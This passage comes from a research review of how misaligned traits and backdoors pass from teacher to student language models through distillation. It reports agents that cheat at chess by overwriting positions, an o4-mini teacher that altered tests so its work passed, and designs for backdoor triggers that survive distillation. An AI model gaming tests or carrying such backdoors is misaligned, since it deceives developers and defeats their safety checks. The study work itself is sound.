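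The results varied greatly between training runs. The three students behind the 35.5% average scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 25.5% with the Llama teacher, up from 16.2% before distillation, but one of its three runs scored only 3.6%. The evidence for transfer to a different base model is therefore much weaker than in Tang and Yen's experiment. In a realistic command-line test by Dang and colleagues, the student first chose an overly permissive file setting in 2 of 26 cases, too few to rule out chance.

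The filter may have affected the results. It kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans in the three main runs, but at least 397 for the controls, so the students trained on different amounts of data. Runs that lost more plans tended to produce more destructive students. A stronger deleting habit in the teacher would explain this, since the filter would remove more plans and more of the habit would transfer. Alternatively, which tasks survived might have given the student information that no single plan contained. Transfer did not require heavy filtering, because students with 14 and 32 billion parameters also became more destructive when the filter kept most of the data.

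A language model checked the filtered plans for any sign of destructive intent and found one bad plan among 1,200 that the word filter had missed. Students trained without that plan were no less destructive on average. The remaining plans contained milder actions than the reversible-action teacher's plans, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious. The researchers could not identify what passed the destructive habit to the students.

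When a task explicitly forbade deletion, the students mostly complied. Most deleted something in 0–3% of trials, though one group reached 14.1%. Another teacher deleted things mainly when a trigger phrase was present. Its students did not inherit this conditional habit, but this teacher had learnt the habit less strongly.

Lists of numbers can transfer an agent's misbehaviour too. *Beyond Owls* used a test in which a model plays chess against an engine so strong that the model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B with a steering vector that made it cheat in nearly every game. Three students with the same base model were trained on the teacher's probabilities for 100,000 lists of numbers. They tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unsteered teacher and of teachers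 with random steering vectors cheated in at most 7.3%, so neither training on numbers alone nor random steering explains the rise.

### From built teachers to accidental misalignment

Researchers deliberately planted the traits in all these teachers, usually with a small and uniform set of examples. Such models, known as model organisms, may be poor guides to tendencies that emerge by accident in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 of them and found signs of the planted behaviour in their activations even on unrelated text. These signs overwhelmed any traces of ordinary chat training. If a teacher's activations carry its trait regardless of topic, its science answers and number lists probably contain more of the trait than those of a model with a flaw that emerged by accident.

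The method used to build the model also matters. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 models with seven training methods and found large differences in how easily interpretability tools could detect the planted behaviour. The differences remained after accounting for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore recommends checking that a built model's activations and reasoning look natural before drawing conclusions from it. None of the distillation experiments above can show how often accidental traits transfer or how strong they are afterwards. The experiments are useful for separating possible causes, which requires a teacher with a known trait and a matching teacher without it.

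Some evidence comes from misbehaviour that nobody planted. The Gemini blackmail trait passed to students through ordinary answers. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) reports another case, found while preparing data for a number puzzle. The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, had to write an arithmetic expression that reached a target number, and a separate test file checked the result. When o4-mini failed to find a solution, it sometimes altered the test. The researchers kept every solution that passed, as is common practice, which left 15,599 examples. About 187 of these (1.2%) had passed by cheating.

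Students fine-tuned on this data hardly ever cheated at first. When reinforcement learning then rewarded them for passing the test, several learnt to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96% of problems and used the teacher's method of disabling the test. Without distillation, it had not learnt to cheat during reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B never learnt to cheat.

Unlike a preference hidden in numbers, this cheating was visible in the training text, so a better filter could have removed it. The delay is more worrying, because a test immediately after distillation would have found almost nothing wrong with Qwen2.5-7B. The concentration of bad examples also mattered. Llama-3.2-3B cheated on fewer than 20% of problems after training on the full dataset, but on about 80% after a separate run with only 100 cheating examples among 2,000.

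*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes earlier Anthropic work in which models that discovered ways to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. According to Askin and colleagues, filtering the cheating episodes out of the training data in that work did not remove the later misalignment. This resembles the result with planted traits, but here the misalignment arose from cheating that the models had discovered themselves.

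Tang and Yen's results also allow a comparison between two unaltered teachers, Qwen3-32B, which avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, and Mistral-Small, which did so in 36.8%. All three student models avoided harm more often when distilled from Qwen than from Mistral (45.6% versus 26.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 25.1% versus 11.3% for Ministral-8B, and 44.7% versus 31.0% for Granite). The teachers differ in many other ways, including how they write and reason, so their difference in harm avoidance may not be the cause. But these gaps of 14 to 19 points are almost as large as those between students of the deliberately altered Qwen teachers.

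A developer may not know that a teacher has such a tendency. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits did not reveal how severe its own models' misalignment was.

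## Backdoors whose trigger is absent from the distillation data

A backdoor is usually harder for a student to inherit than a preference or an attitude to risk. Those traits slightly change much of what a teacher writes, so even its science answers and number lists can pass them on. A backdoor changes the teacher's behaviour only when the trigger is present. If the distillation prompts never contain the trigger, most backdoors fail to reach the student. The exceptions mainly involve backdoors designed to survive distillation or students that learn from the teacher's output probabilities.

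### Why a rare trigger leaves no signal

Compare a backdoored teacher with a clean one that is otherwise identical. Let *q*<sub>b</sub> and *q*<sub>c</sub> be their probabilities for the next token. If the backdoor is well hidden, then for any prompt *x* without the trigger and every token *v*,

$$q_b(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \approx q_c(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

On prompts without the trigger, the backdoored teacher and the clean one would write much the same answers for sequence distillation and give much the same targets for logit distillation. The loss is therefore almost identical with either teacher, and the student of the backdoored teacher ends up like the student of the clean one.

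The calculation behind subliminal learning leads to the same conclusion. Planting a backdoor may change the teacher's weights a lot, but if the teacher's outputs on ordinary text stay the same, the student's first training step is close to zero, even when the two models share a base model.

An attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because the student can learn a backdoor only if it affects the teacher's ordinary answers, and that makes the backdoor easier to notice.

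Sumit and colleagues tested whether the "tq" refusal backdoor described earlier transfers when the distillation data contains no triggers. Their teachers refused at least 96% of triggered inputs on average. After distillation on 3,000 clean prompts, the students refused at most 2.4%, and their selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in all three model families.

This protection depends on the trigger being absent. Fu and colleagues found that on-policy distillation produced attack success rates of 32% to 72% when only 0.5% of the prompts contained the trigger.

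### Six existing backdoors

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested whether backdoors from earlier research would pass to a student. They collected six backdoored versions of Llama 2, each of which gives harmful help when its trigger is present. For each teacher, they used logit distillation to train an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on the teacher's answers to Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general instructions. They then gave every model 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and had a language model judge the answers.

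| Trigger | Teacher: with trigger | Teacher: without | Student: with trigger | Student: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several words | 10.3% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several words together | 36.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| The phrase "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| Discussion of OpenAI | 19.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
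| The word "SUDO" | 93.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

No student's rate of harmful help exceeded 6%. The trigger did not raise that rate in three of the six students, and raised it by at most three percentage points in the others.

Five of these teachers provide only a weak test because they responded to their own triggers in just 10% to 37% of cases, so their students had little backdoor behavior to inherit. The "SUDO" teacher provides a stronger test because it gave harmful help on 93.3% of triggered requests. Its student did so on only 2.0%.

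De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to the choice of triggers. Earlier researchers had picked words that rarely come up in normal use, so that nobody would set off the backdoor by accident. De Muri and colleagues found these triggers in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions.

### Earlier work on image classifiers

Researchers had already used distillation to defend image classifiers against backdoors. A developer would train a teacher on a large dataset from an untrusted source, then distil it with a smaller, trusted dataset that the attacker could not access.

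Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *INK* that this defence worked against four ordinary image backdoors, reducing the attack success rate from 79–99% in the teachers to at most 3.5% in the students. But it failed against a backdoor triggered by high image variance, meaning that brightness varies a lot across the picture. Any large collection of photographs includes some with high variance, so the teacher mislabelled part of the trusted data and the student learnt from those labels. The attack success rate in these students was 85–100%, even when their design differed from the teacher's.

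Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, extended the study of this problem to language models, mainly on tasks such as classifying a text as positive or negative. Triggers chosen in advance transferred poorly, while triggers optimized for distillation transferred in over 80% of cases. The attacker had to know which dataset the developer would use and the student's general model type.

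### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues showed a similar weakness in chat models. Their trigger is a combination of words that are each common in ordinary instructions but seldom appear together. The teacher reliably shows the backdoor behaviour only when all the words are present, so its answers to ordinary prompts look normal. But any one of these words alone makes the behaviour slightly more likely, and in logit distillation the student can learn from that small change.

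A simplified example shows how small changes could add up to a backdoor. Suppose the behaviour normally has a probability of 0.1%, and each of three words adds 3 to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The probability is then 2% with one word, 29% with two and 89% with all three. A student that has only seen the words separately can learn the effect of each. If the effects also add up in the student, it will show the behaviour when all three words appear, despite never having seen them together. Real models may not combine the effects by simple addition.

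The example also suggests why sequence distillation is less likely to pass on such a backdoor. When a prompt contains one of the words, the teacher writes a normal answer about 98 times out of 100. Each normal answer slightly lowers the student's probability of the backdoor behaviour, and each of the other two raises it sharply. On average, these updates move the student toward the teacher's 2% probability, but a small dataset may contain few backdoor answers, and a developer who deletes them removes the signal. In logit distillation, the student is trained on the 2% probability whenever a prompt contains one of the words, even if the teacher's answer is normal.

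To test the explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of their trigger words, then gradually put the instructions back. The more they restored, the more strongly the backdoor transferred. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the words, probably because there were so many of them. Each word appeared between about 3,800 and 5,400 times. All three appeared together only 128 times, so the data did contain the complete trigger, but it was not the main source of the transfer.

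### How strongly these backdoors transfer

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher and Llama 3.2 3B as the student. One teacher gave harmful help when the trigger was present, and another answered in French. The table shows the results for triggers chosen to suit Alpaca, after distillation on Alpaca itself and on three other public datasets:

| Distillation data | Harmful help: with trigger | Harmful help: without | Harmful help: clean teacher's student, without trigger | French: with trigger | French: without |
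|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 23.9% | 1.9% | 10.0% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| ShareGPT (real conversations) | 7.8% | 2.2% | 9.0% | 13.4% | 3.5% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 8.9% | 2.3% | 9.0% | 50.2% | 1.9% |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 (mathematics) | 24.0% | 15.8% | 20.0% | 10.6% | 0.2% |

The French results are the clearest evidence of transfer. Students of a clean teacher never answered in French, so the backdoored teacher must have caused the change.

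The results for harmful help are harder to interpret. Without the trigger, the backdoored teacher's students were safer than the clean teacher's, probably because the backdoored teacher had extra training in refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger. On ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca, adding the trigger made these students about as harmful as the clean teacher's students were without it. The trigger may therefore have cancelled the extra caution without making the students more harmful than an ordinary model. Testing the clean teacher's students with the trigger words would help settle this.

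The harmful backdoor transferred much more strongly to a student distilled on ShareGPT when the researchers chose triggers to suit three datasets, including ShareGPT. This student gave harmful help on 59.9% of requests with the trigger and 6.4% without it. A student distilled on Alpaca from the same teacher gave harmful help on only 16.9% of requests with the trigger, so choosing triggers to suit more datasets does not improve transfer on all of them.

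An attacker therefore needs some idea of what text the developer will use, but doesn't necessarily need to know the exact dataset. Words that are common in general instructions are often common elsewhere, which may explain why the French backdoor chosen for Alpaca also transferred through programming data. Triggers chosen for mathematics transferred poorly to other subjects. De Muri and colleagues consider the attack realistic because developers often use the same few public datasets.

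The researchers also tried three other pairs of models, again with triggers chosen for Alpaca and distillation on Alpaca:

| Teacher and student | Harmful help: with trigger | Harmful help: without | French: with trigger | French: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 5.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 21.1% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

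The Qwen student had an attack success rate of 63.3% with the trigger, but it also gave harmful help on 45.3% of requests without it, so a developer would probably notice that it was unsafe. The Mistral student did not inherit the harmful backdoor, since the trigger made no difference. It did inherit the French backdoor, more strongly than the other two students in the table, even though a different company had built its teacher. Unlike most preferences passed on through lists of numbers, these backdoors do not require the teacher and student to share a base model.

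### Four routes compared

These experiments all used logit distillation. To find out how much the method matters, Mansurov and colleagues compared sequence and logit distillation, each on number lists and on answers to Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions. Each of the four combinations used 3,000 examples. The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and a Gemma model called Gemma-4B in the study. Each teacher had one student of its own size and one smaller one.

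The researchers trained the teachers to refuse when they saw one of four triggers, which were the rare word "BadMagic", two five-digit numbers, and a combination of common words like those of De Muri and colleagues. Every teacher refused on at least 98.5% of triggered prompts. The table shows how often the students refused when the common-word trigger was present:

| Student | Before distillation | Sequence, numbers | Sequence, Dolly | Logit, numbers | Logit, Dolly |
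|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

Sequence distillation transferred almost nothing. The average refusal rate was 1.1% with either kind of text, up from 0.75% before distillation. Logit distillation on Dolly raised the average to 57.5%. The students trained on the same text under both methods, so the difference must come from the teacher's probabilities.

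The smaller students inherited less of the backdoor, but size may not be the only reason. Only the same-size students started from the same weights as their teachers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of shared starting weights.

After logit distillation on Dolly, Gemma-4B refused 41.5% to 46.0% of prompts that contained a rare trigger ("BadMagic" or one of the five-digit numbers), but only 3% to 4% of the same prompts without it. The other students refused 6.5% to 27.0% of prompts with a rare trigger, which was still above their rates on clean prompts. By the missing-signal argument, these backdoors should have disappeared, as the six older ones did when De Muri and colleagues also used logit distillation.

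One possible explanation is that the students learnt to refuse any prompt containing something out of place. Mansurov and colleagues found that many of the Qwen3-1.7B students' refusals cited the trigger as the problem. One student declined to write a database query because "BadMagic" was not valid syntax, and another treated 19152 as a mistaken year. Of the 60 refusals the team examined for the three rare triggers, 14 were of this kind. They would be hard to recognize in an audit because they resemble sensible complaints about bad input.

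A similar problem affects the common-word trigger. Inserting several words at random often made the prompt ungrammatical, and students frequently replied that they did not understand the question. The original models answered the same prompts, so distillation changed the students. But the study had no clean-teacher control for the backdoor and did not test wrong strings or other word combinations. The 85.5% could therefore include refusals that any badly written prompt would cause.

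The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. When Mansurov and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the teacher's exact refusal sentence, every student scored 0.0%, including the one that otherwise scored 85.5%. Sumit and colleagues used a similar rule, so they might also have missed some paraphrased refusals in their near-zero results. Mansurov and colleagues checked 50 of their language model's judgements by hand and agreed with 98% of them, so its counts are probably accurate. However, most of their results come from a single training run.

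Sequence distillation may also have had an effect that the refusal rates do not show. On triggered prompts, the typical probability that Gemma-4B gave to each token of the fixed refusal sentence rose from 4% to about 25% after sequence distillation on Dolly (an average log probability of −3.20 before and −1.38 after). Logit distillation raised it to 56%. Without a clean-teacher control, it is unclear how much of either increase came from the backdoor.

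### Benchmark knowledge through the same routes

Mansurov and colleagues contrast these backdoors with knowledge of benchmark questions, which they found could pass to students through all four routes. They fine-tuned one set of teachers on 448 science questions from GPQA and another on the training questions of ARC-Challenge. The distillation data contained none of these questions. They then tested the students on GPQA Diamond, whose 198 questions the first set of teachers had been trained on, and on the ARC-Challenge test, whose questions neither the teachers nor the students had been trained on.

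Averaged over the four students, GPQA scores rose by between 1.9 and 4.8 percentage points, depending on the route. ARC scores rose by between 1.9 and 3.2 points. But as the clean-teacher control described earlier showed, part of the gain did not come from the benchmark questions. The researchers ran this control only for Qwen3-0.6B:

| Route | GPQA: clean teacher | GPQA: GPQA-trained teacher | GPQA difference | Difference in questions | ARC difference |
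|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence, numbers | 28.28% | 29.80% | 1.52 points | 3 | 8.87 points |
| Logit, numbers | 28.28% | 29.29% | 1.01 points | 2 | 3.50 points |
| Sequence, Dolly | 26.26% | 31.31% | 5.05 points | 10 | 8.02 points |
| Logit, Dolly | 25.76% | 29.80% | 4.04 points | 8 | 7.68 points |

The GPQA differences are too small to establish that knowledge passed through every route. Each question has four options, so guessing gives an average score of 25%, and none of the scores in the table is much higher. If two models guessed independently on all 198 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of

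$$\sqrt{2 \times 198 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 8.6 \text{ questions}$$

The gaps of two and three questions from number lists are well within this range, and the largest gap, ten questions, is only slightly outside it. Gemma-4B's GPQA score fell by half a point after logit distillation on numbers.

The ARC results for Qwen3-0.6B are much stronger, because that test has over a thousand questions and the differences are mostly larger. The teacher had not seen the test questions, so the student probably gained some skill at this kind of question rather than a set of memorized answers. Part of that skill may be answering in the expected format, because the teacher had learnt to reply with a single letter and the student is scored on the same format.

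The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC. Mansurov and colleagues point out that Gemma-4B already scored 89.42% and had little room to improve. Its teacher scored slightly lower, at 88.57%. This doesn't explain why Gemma-2B, which started more than ten points below the teacher, changed by less than one point on every route.

The evidence that benchmark gains transfer to students when backdoors do not is strongest for Qwen students trained on Dolly answers. In Qwen3-0.6B, sequence distillation on these answers clearly improved ARC performance but produced no triggered refusals. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training changes the teacher's probabilities in many contexts, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger appears. This fits the missing-signal argument, but the study did not measure how much either kind of training changed the teacher's probabilities on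 the distillation data.

The ARC gain from number lists needs more evidence. It transferred from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to a 0.6-billion-parameter one, whereas Blank and colleagues found that preferences did not transfer through numbers between Qwen models of different sizes. Skills might transfer differently from preferences, but one training run is not enough to show that.

### A backdoor passed on through numbers

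*Beyond Owls* provides the strongest evidence that clean data does not fully protect against backdoors. Its teacher, based on Qwen3.5-9B, learnt to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. A student with the same base then trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position in 90,000 lists of numbers, which contained no names or French.

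Afterwards, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training data and on 0.0% of prompts with male names or no name. It had therefore learnt part of the condition as well as the behaviour. The rate was 20.2% for female names the teacher had not trained on and 17.3% when the prompts followed a new template.

This result is consistent with the earlier calculation, which requires only that the student's step be small when the teacher's outputs hardly change. If training the teacher on the rule slightly altered its probabilities for numbers, a student with the same base could learn some of the rule from many such examples. The kind of trigger may also matter. A model already distinguishes female from male names before anyone plants a backdoor, so the student might only need to link one of those categories to French. A model has no such existing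 category for an arbitrary string such as "tq". Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of trigger under the same conditions.

The backdoor also transferred when the student trained only on the numbers, without the teacher's probabilities. But this took 4.5 million lists, fifty times as many, and a different teacher whose backdoor came from a steering vector.

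## Backdoors whose trigger appears in the distillation prompts

Backdoors with rare triggers usually fail to transfer because the student never sees how the teacher responds to the trigger. A few prompts that contain the trigger show the student that response. In several of the experiments below, putting the trigger in 5% of the prompts or fewer was enough to pass on a backdoor that otherwise would not have transferred.

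To plant this kind of backdoor in a student, an attacker must influence both the teacher and the distillation prompts. The attacker might publish a backdoored model with a set of distillation prompts, or post prompts where developers collect data. The backdoored teacher supplies the answers or probabilities the student learns from, so the attacker does not write any of them. The attacker also does not control the student's training.

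### Sparse triggers in on-policy distillation

Fu and colleagues tested on-policy distillation with four teacher-student pairs. They distilled a Llama teacher with 3 billion parameters into two students, one with 3 billion and one with 1 billion. They also distilled a Qwen2.5 teacher with 7 billion parameters into a student with 1.5 billion, and a Qwen3 teacher with 32 billion into a student with 8 billion. Every teacher showed the backdoor behaviour on at least 85% of prompts with the trigger and at most 10% of prompts without it.

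Each student trained on 9,600 prompts, in 150 updates of 64 prompts each. At 0.5% exposure, only 48 prompts contained the trigger, or about one for every three updates. The students' attack success rates for harmful help still ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%. At 2% exposure (192 prompts), the rate exceeded 60% in several pairs and reached 89.2% in the Llama pair of equal size.

Other behaviours transferred too. With 2% exposure, a trigger that made the model label positive texts as negative worked over 90% of the time in every pair. A trigger that made it talk like a pirate worked 69% to 77% of the time.

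The team used the Llama pair of equal size to compare four forms of distillation, again with 2% exposure. The figures after ± show the spread across runs:

| Method | Who writes the text | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Student | 89.2% ± 8.8 | 15.8% ± 13.8 | 73.3 ± 11.8 points |
| Logit distillation, forward divergence | Teacher | 61.7% ± 7.6 | 8.3% ± 2.9 | 53.3 ± 5.8 points |
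| Sequence distillation | Teacher | 56.7% ± 10.4 | 6.7% ± 2.9 | 50.0 ± 13.2 points |
| Logit distillation, reverse divergence | Teacher | 53.3% ± 2.9 | 16.7% ± 12.6 | 36.7 ± 10.4 points |

The method in the last row uses the same loss as on-policy distillation but trains on fixed text from the teacher. Its difference between triggered and clean prompts was half as large as on-policy distillation's, so training on the student's own text seems to matter more than the choice of divergence. The runs varied too much to rank the other three methods with confidence, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

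The experiment also does not show whether the student's backdoor responds only to the trigger. In the test pairs, the trigger was a rare word and the clean prompt had a more common word in its place. A student that reacted to any rare word would have passed this test, and the team did not try other rare words.

### How harmless answers can transmit a backdoor

Like Askin and colleagues in their misalignment experiments, Fu and colleagues tested whether the student was learning from harmful answers that it wrote by chance. They removed every such answer before the teacher scored the rest. The attack success rate still rose with trigger exposure, much as it had without the filter.

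A simplified example shows how a refusal can transmit the backdoor. Suppose an answer can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with help, and the student gives these probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. On a clean prompt the teacher gives the same probabilities, so the reverse divergence is zero and the student has nothing to change. When the prompt contains the trigger, the teacher gives 0.20 to the refusal and 0.80 to help. The divergence is then

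$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.20}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.80}\approx 1.54$$

Training lowers this number by making a refusal less likely when the trigger is present. So even when the student writes a safe answer, training on it can move the student towards the backdoor. Filtering the student's answers removes the harmful text but doesn't change the teacher's probabilities for the safe text.

The next test used the averaging control described earlier, which makes the teacher's probabilities the same for triggered and clean prompts. In the example, the averaged probabilities are 0.83 for refusal and 0.17 for help, with or without the trigger. The difference between the students' behaviour on triggered and clean prompts then fell almost to zero.

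A further test kept the size of the teacher's probability difference but reversed its direction in half of the pairs, so the trigger no longer consistently favoured the harmful behaviour. This also weakened the backdoor, and in some cases the student became more harmful without the trigger than with it. A large difference in the teacher's probabilities is therefore not enough unless it points the same way each time the trigger appears.

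### Ten prompts repeated sixteen times

Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, studied developers who use a safe-looking teacher to make a student refuse more harmful requests. Their Qwen2.5 teachers refused almost all such requests unless the prompt contained the string "SUDO". Each student trained on 1,000 clean prompts plus between 10 and 100 prompts with the trigger, and the loss covered the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. After eight passes through the prompts, the students' attack success rates were:

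| Teacher and student | 10 triggered prompts | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B to 3B | 2.4% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| 7B to 7B | 1.4% | 49.7% | 82.7% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| 3B to 1.5B | 0.7% | 0.8% | 20.1% | 39.7% | 98.4% |
| 7B to 3B | 0.8% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 9.9% | 52.3% |
| 7B to 1.5B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 83.7% |

Students smaller than their teachers needed more triggered prompts to inherit the backdoor, but they still inherited it when given enough of them. As in the experiment by Mansurov and colleagues, only the same-size students shared their teachers' starting weights, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

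The rates on the left of the table are low partly because the students trained only briefly. With the same 10 triggered prompts, the 3B student of the 3B teacher reached about 67% after 16 passes, and the 7B student of the 7B teacher reached 27%. The students smaller than their teachers stayed near zero with 10 prompts, but with 30 prompts the 1.5B student of the 3B teacher rose from 0.8% to 80.9% over the 16 passes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a new answer on each pass, so repeating a prompt gives the teacher new text to score.

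Meanwhile, the students became safer on ordinary tests. Before distillation, the 3B model gave harmful answers to 33.0% of harmful requests without the trigger. After training with 50 triggered prompts from the 3B teacher, it gave harmful answers to only 3.9% without the trigger, but 73.7% with it. A developer who tested only requests without the trigger would conclude that the training had worked.

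Students learned the backdoor later when the loss scored only the token they drew. After 12 passes with 10 triggered prompts, the 3B student's attack success rate was 1.9% with this loss and 44.7% with the 16-token loss. With 50 triggered prompts, the rates for the 1.5B student of the 3B teacher were 18.6% and 91.3% after 12 passes. After 16 passes, the gap had narrowed, with rates of 80.4% and 96.1%.

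Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to the fact that only some tokens receive direct feedback. At first, the student almost never chooses the tokens that would begin a harmful answer, so the teacher's preference for them has little direct effect. Training slowly lowers the probability of the refusal, which raises the probability of these tokens until they receive direct feedback too. In support of this, the 3B student's choice of tokens on triggered prompts became more like the teacher's before the attack success rate rose. However, transfer was sometimes faster with a loss over four tokens than with one over sixteen, so including more tokens doesn't always speed it up.

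Fu and colleagues found faster transfer, with success rates of at least 31.7% after the student saw 48 triggered prompts once. They compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which may have helped, but their triggers, teachers and training settings also differed. Neither they nor Luo and colleagues tested strings similar to the trigger, so neither study shows whether the student learnt the same trigger as the teacher or a broader one.

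### Selectivity before and after distillation

Sumit and colleagues tested this with the trigger "tq". Their teachers had 3 or 4 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The students came from the same families and had 0.5 billion parameters for Qwen and 1 billion for Llama and Gemma. In each family, three teachers learnt the trigger at random places in the instruction and three learnt it at the end. The students were trained with a mixture of logit and sequence distillation, and 5% of the prompts contained the trigger.

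The Qwen teachers with random trigger positions refused on 96% of inputs with the trigger and 51% of inputs with a wrong string, a selectivity of 0.45. Their students refused on 16% and 19% respectively, a selectivity of −0.03. The students also refused on 12% of inputs with no added string. They had become somewhat more likely to refuse in general but had not learnt the trigger.

The averages for all six combinations show that selectivity can fall or rise for several reasons:

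| Family and trigger position | Teacher: trigger | Teacher: wrong strings | Student: trigger | Student: wrong strings | Selectivity, teacher → student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3% | 51.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% | 0.45 → −0.03 |
| Llama, random | 99.5% | 38.3% | 47.4% | 28.4% | 0.61 → 0.19 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% | 14.1% | 79.2% | 25.5% | 0.86 → 0.54 |
| Qwen, end | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 43.7% | 0.01 → 0.51 |
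| Llama, end | 100.0% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 5.8% | 0.29 → 0.91 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7% | 13.1% | 97.4% | 16.9% | 0.87 → 0.81 |

When the trigger appeared at random positions, every student was less selective than its teacher. The backdoor failed to transfer to the Qwen students. It mostly transferred to the Gemma students, but they reacted to wrong strings more often than their teachers did. When the trigger was at the end, the Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers. The Llama teachers refused on most wrong strings, while their students had a precise backdoor, a large change that would not have shown up in the attack success rate alone.

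The Qwen students still refused about 96% of inputs that contained a longer trigger, the sentence "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate" added at the end. But they also refused 56% of the time after unrelated sentences, compared with 45% for their teachers.

### When the poisoned examples are enough

A student could hardly have copied a precise backdoor from an imprecise teacher. The Llama teachers trained with the trigger at the end had selectivities between 0.09 and 0.61, yet all three of their students reached about 0.91. The no-teacher students, who learnt from human-written answers and the fixed refusal, show where the precision came from:

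| Family and trigger position | Distilled: trigger | No teacher: trigger | Distilled: selectivity | No teacher: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 16.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama, random | 47.4% | 15.3% | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, random | 79.2% | 30.6% | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, end | 95.0% | 10.4% | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, end | 96.9% | 92.1% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, end | 97.4% | 87.7% | 0.81 | 0.77 |

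When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, 150 poisoned examples were enough to teach Llama and Gemma students almost the whole backdoor, and the teacher added little beyond labelling those prompts with a refusal. When the trigger's position was random, the teacher made a clear difference in both model families. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a trigger in a fixed place gives a consistent signal that a student can learn on its own, while a trigger that moves around appears in 150 different contexts and is harder to pick out.

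Even when the trigger was at the end, the Qwen students needed the teacher, but mainly for its text rather than its probabilities. Students trained only on the teacher's text refused on 62% of triggered inputs and had a selectivity of 0.40, about three quarters of the way from the no-teacher students to the distilled ones. Their 150 poisoned examples ended in the same refusal as those of the no-teacher students, so the improvement must have come from the teacher's 2,850 clean answers.

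The researchers think the teacher's clean answers were easier to learn. The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on text from the teacher and 1.9 to 2.1 on human-written answers, which may have left the small student more capacity for the poisoned examples. If so, the clean answers could have helped without carrying any trace of the backdoor, and answers from a clean Qwen teacher, which the study did not test, might have helped just as much.

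The training data also determined where in the prompt the backdoor worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt still refused on 44%, 84% and 89% of inputs when the trigger was inside the instruction instead. Their students refused on only 10% to 14% of these inputs, but on 85% to 88% when the trigger was at the end. The no-teacher students also refused mainly when the trigger was at the end.

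### How much exposure a backdoor needs

These results are consistent with the disappearance of rare triggers from clean distillation data. If a share ρ of the training prompts contains the trigger, the average loss is

$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \rho\,L_{\text{triggered}}$$

When ρ is zero, the second term disappears, and the teacher's response to the trigger has no direct effect on the student. When ρ is small but above zero, the student can lower the second term by learning the backdoor. This barely raises the first term if the new behaviour appears only with the trigger, so training on the clean examples does little to prevent it.

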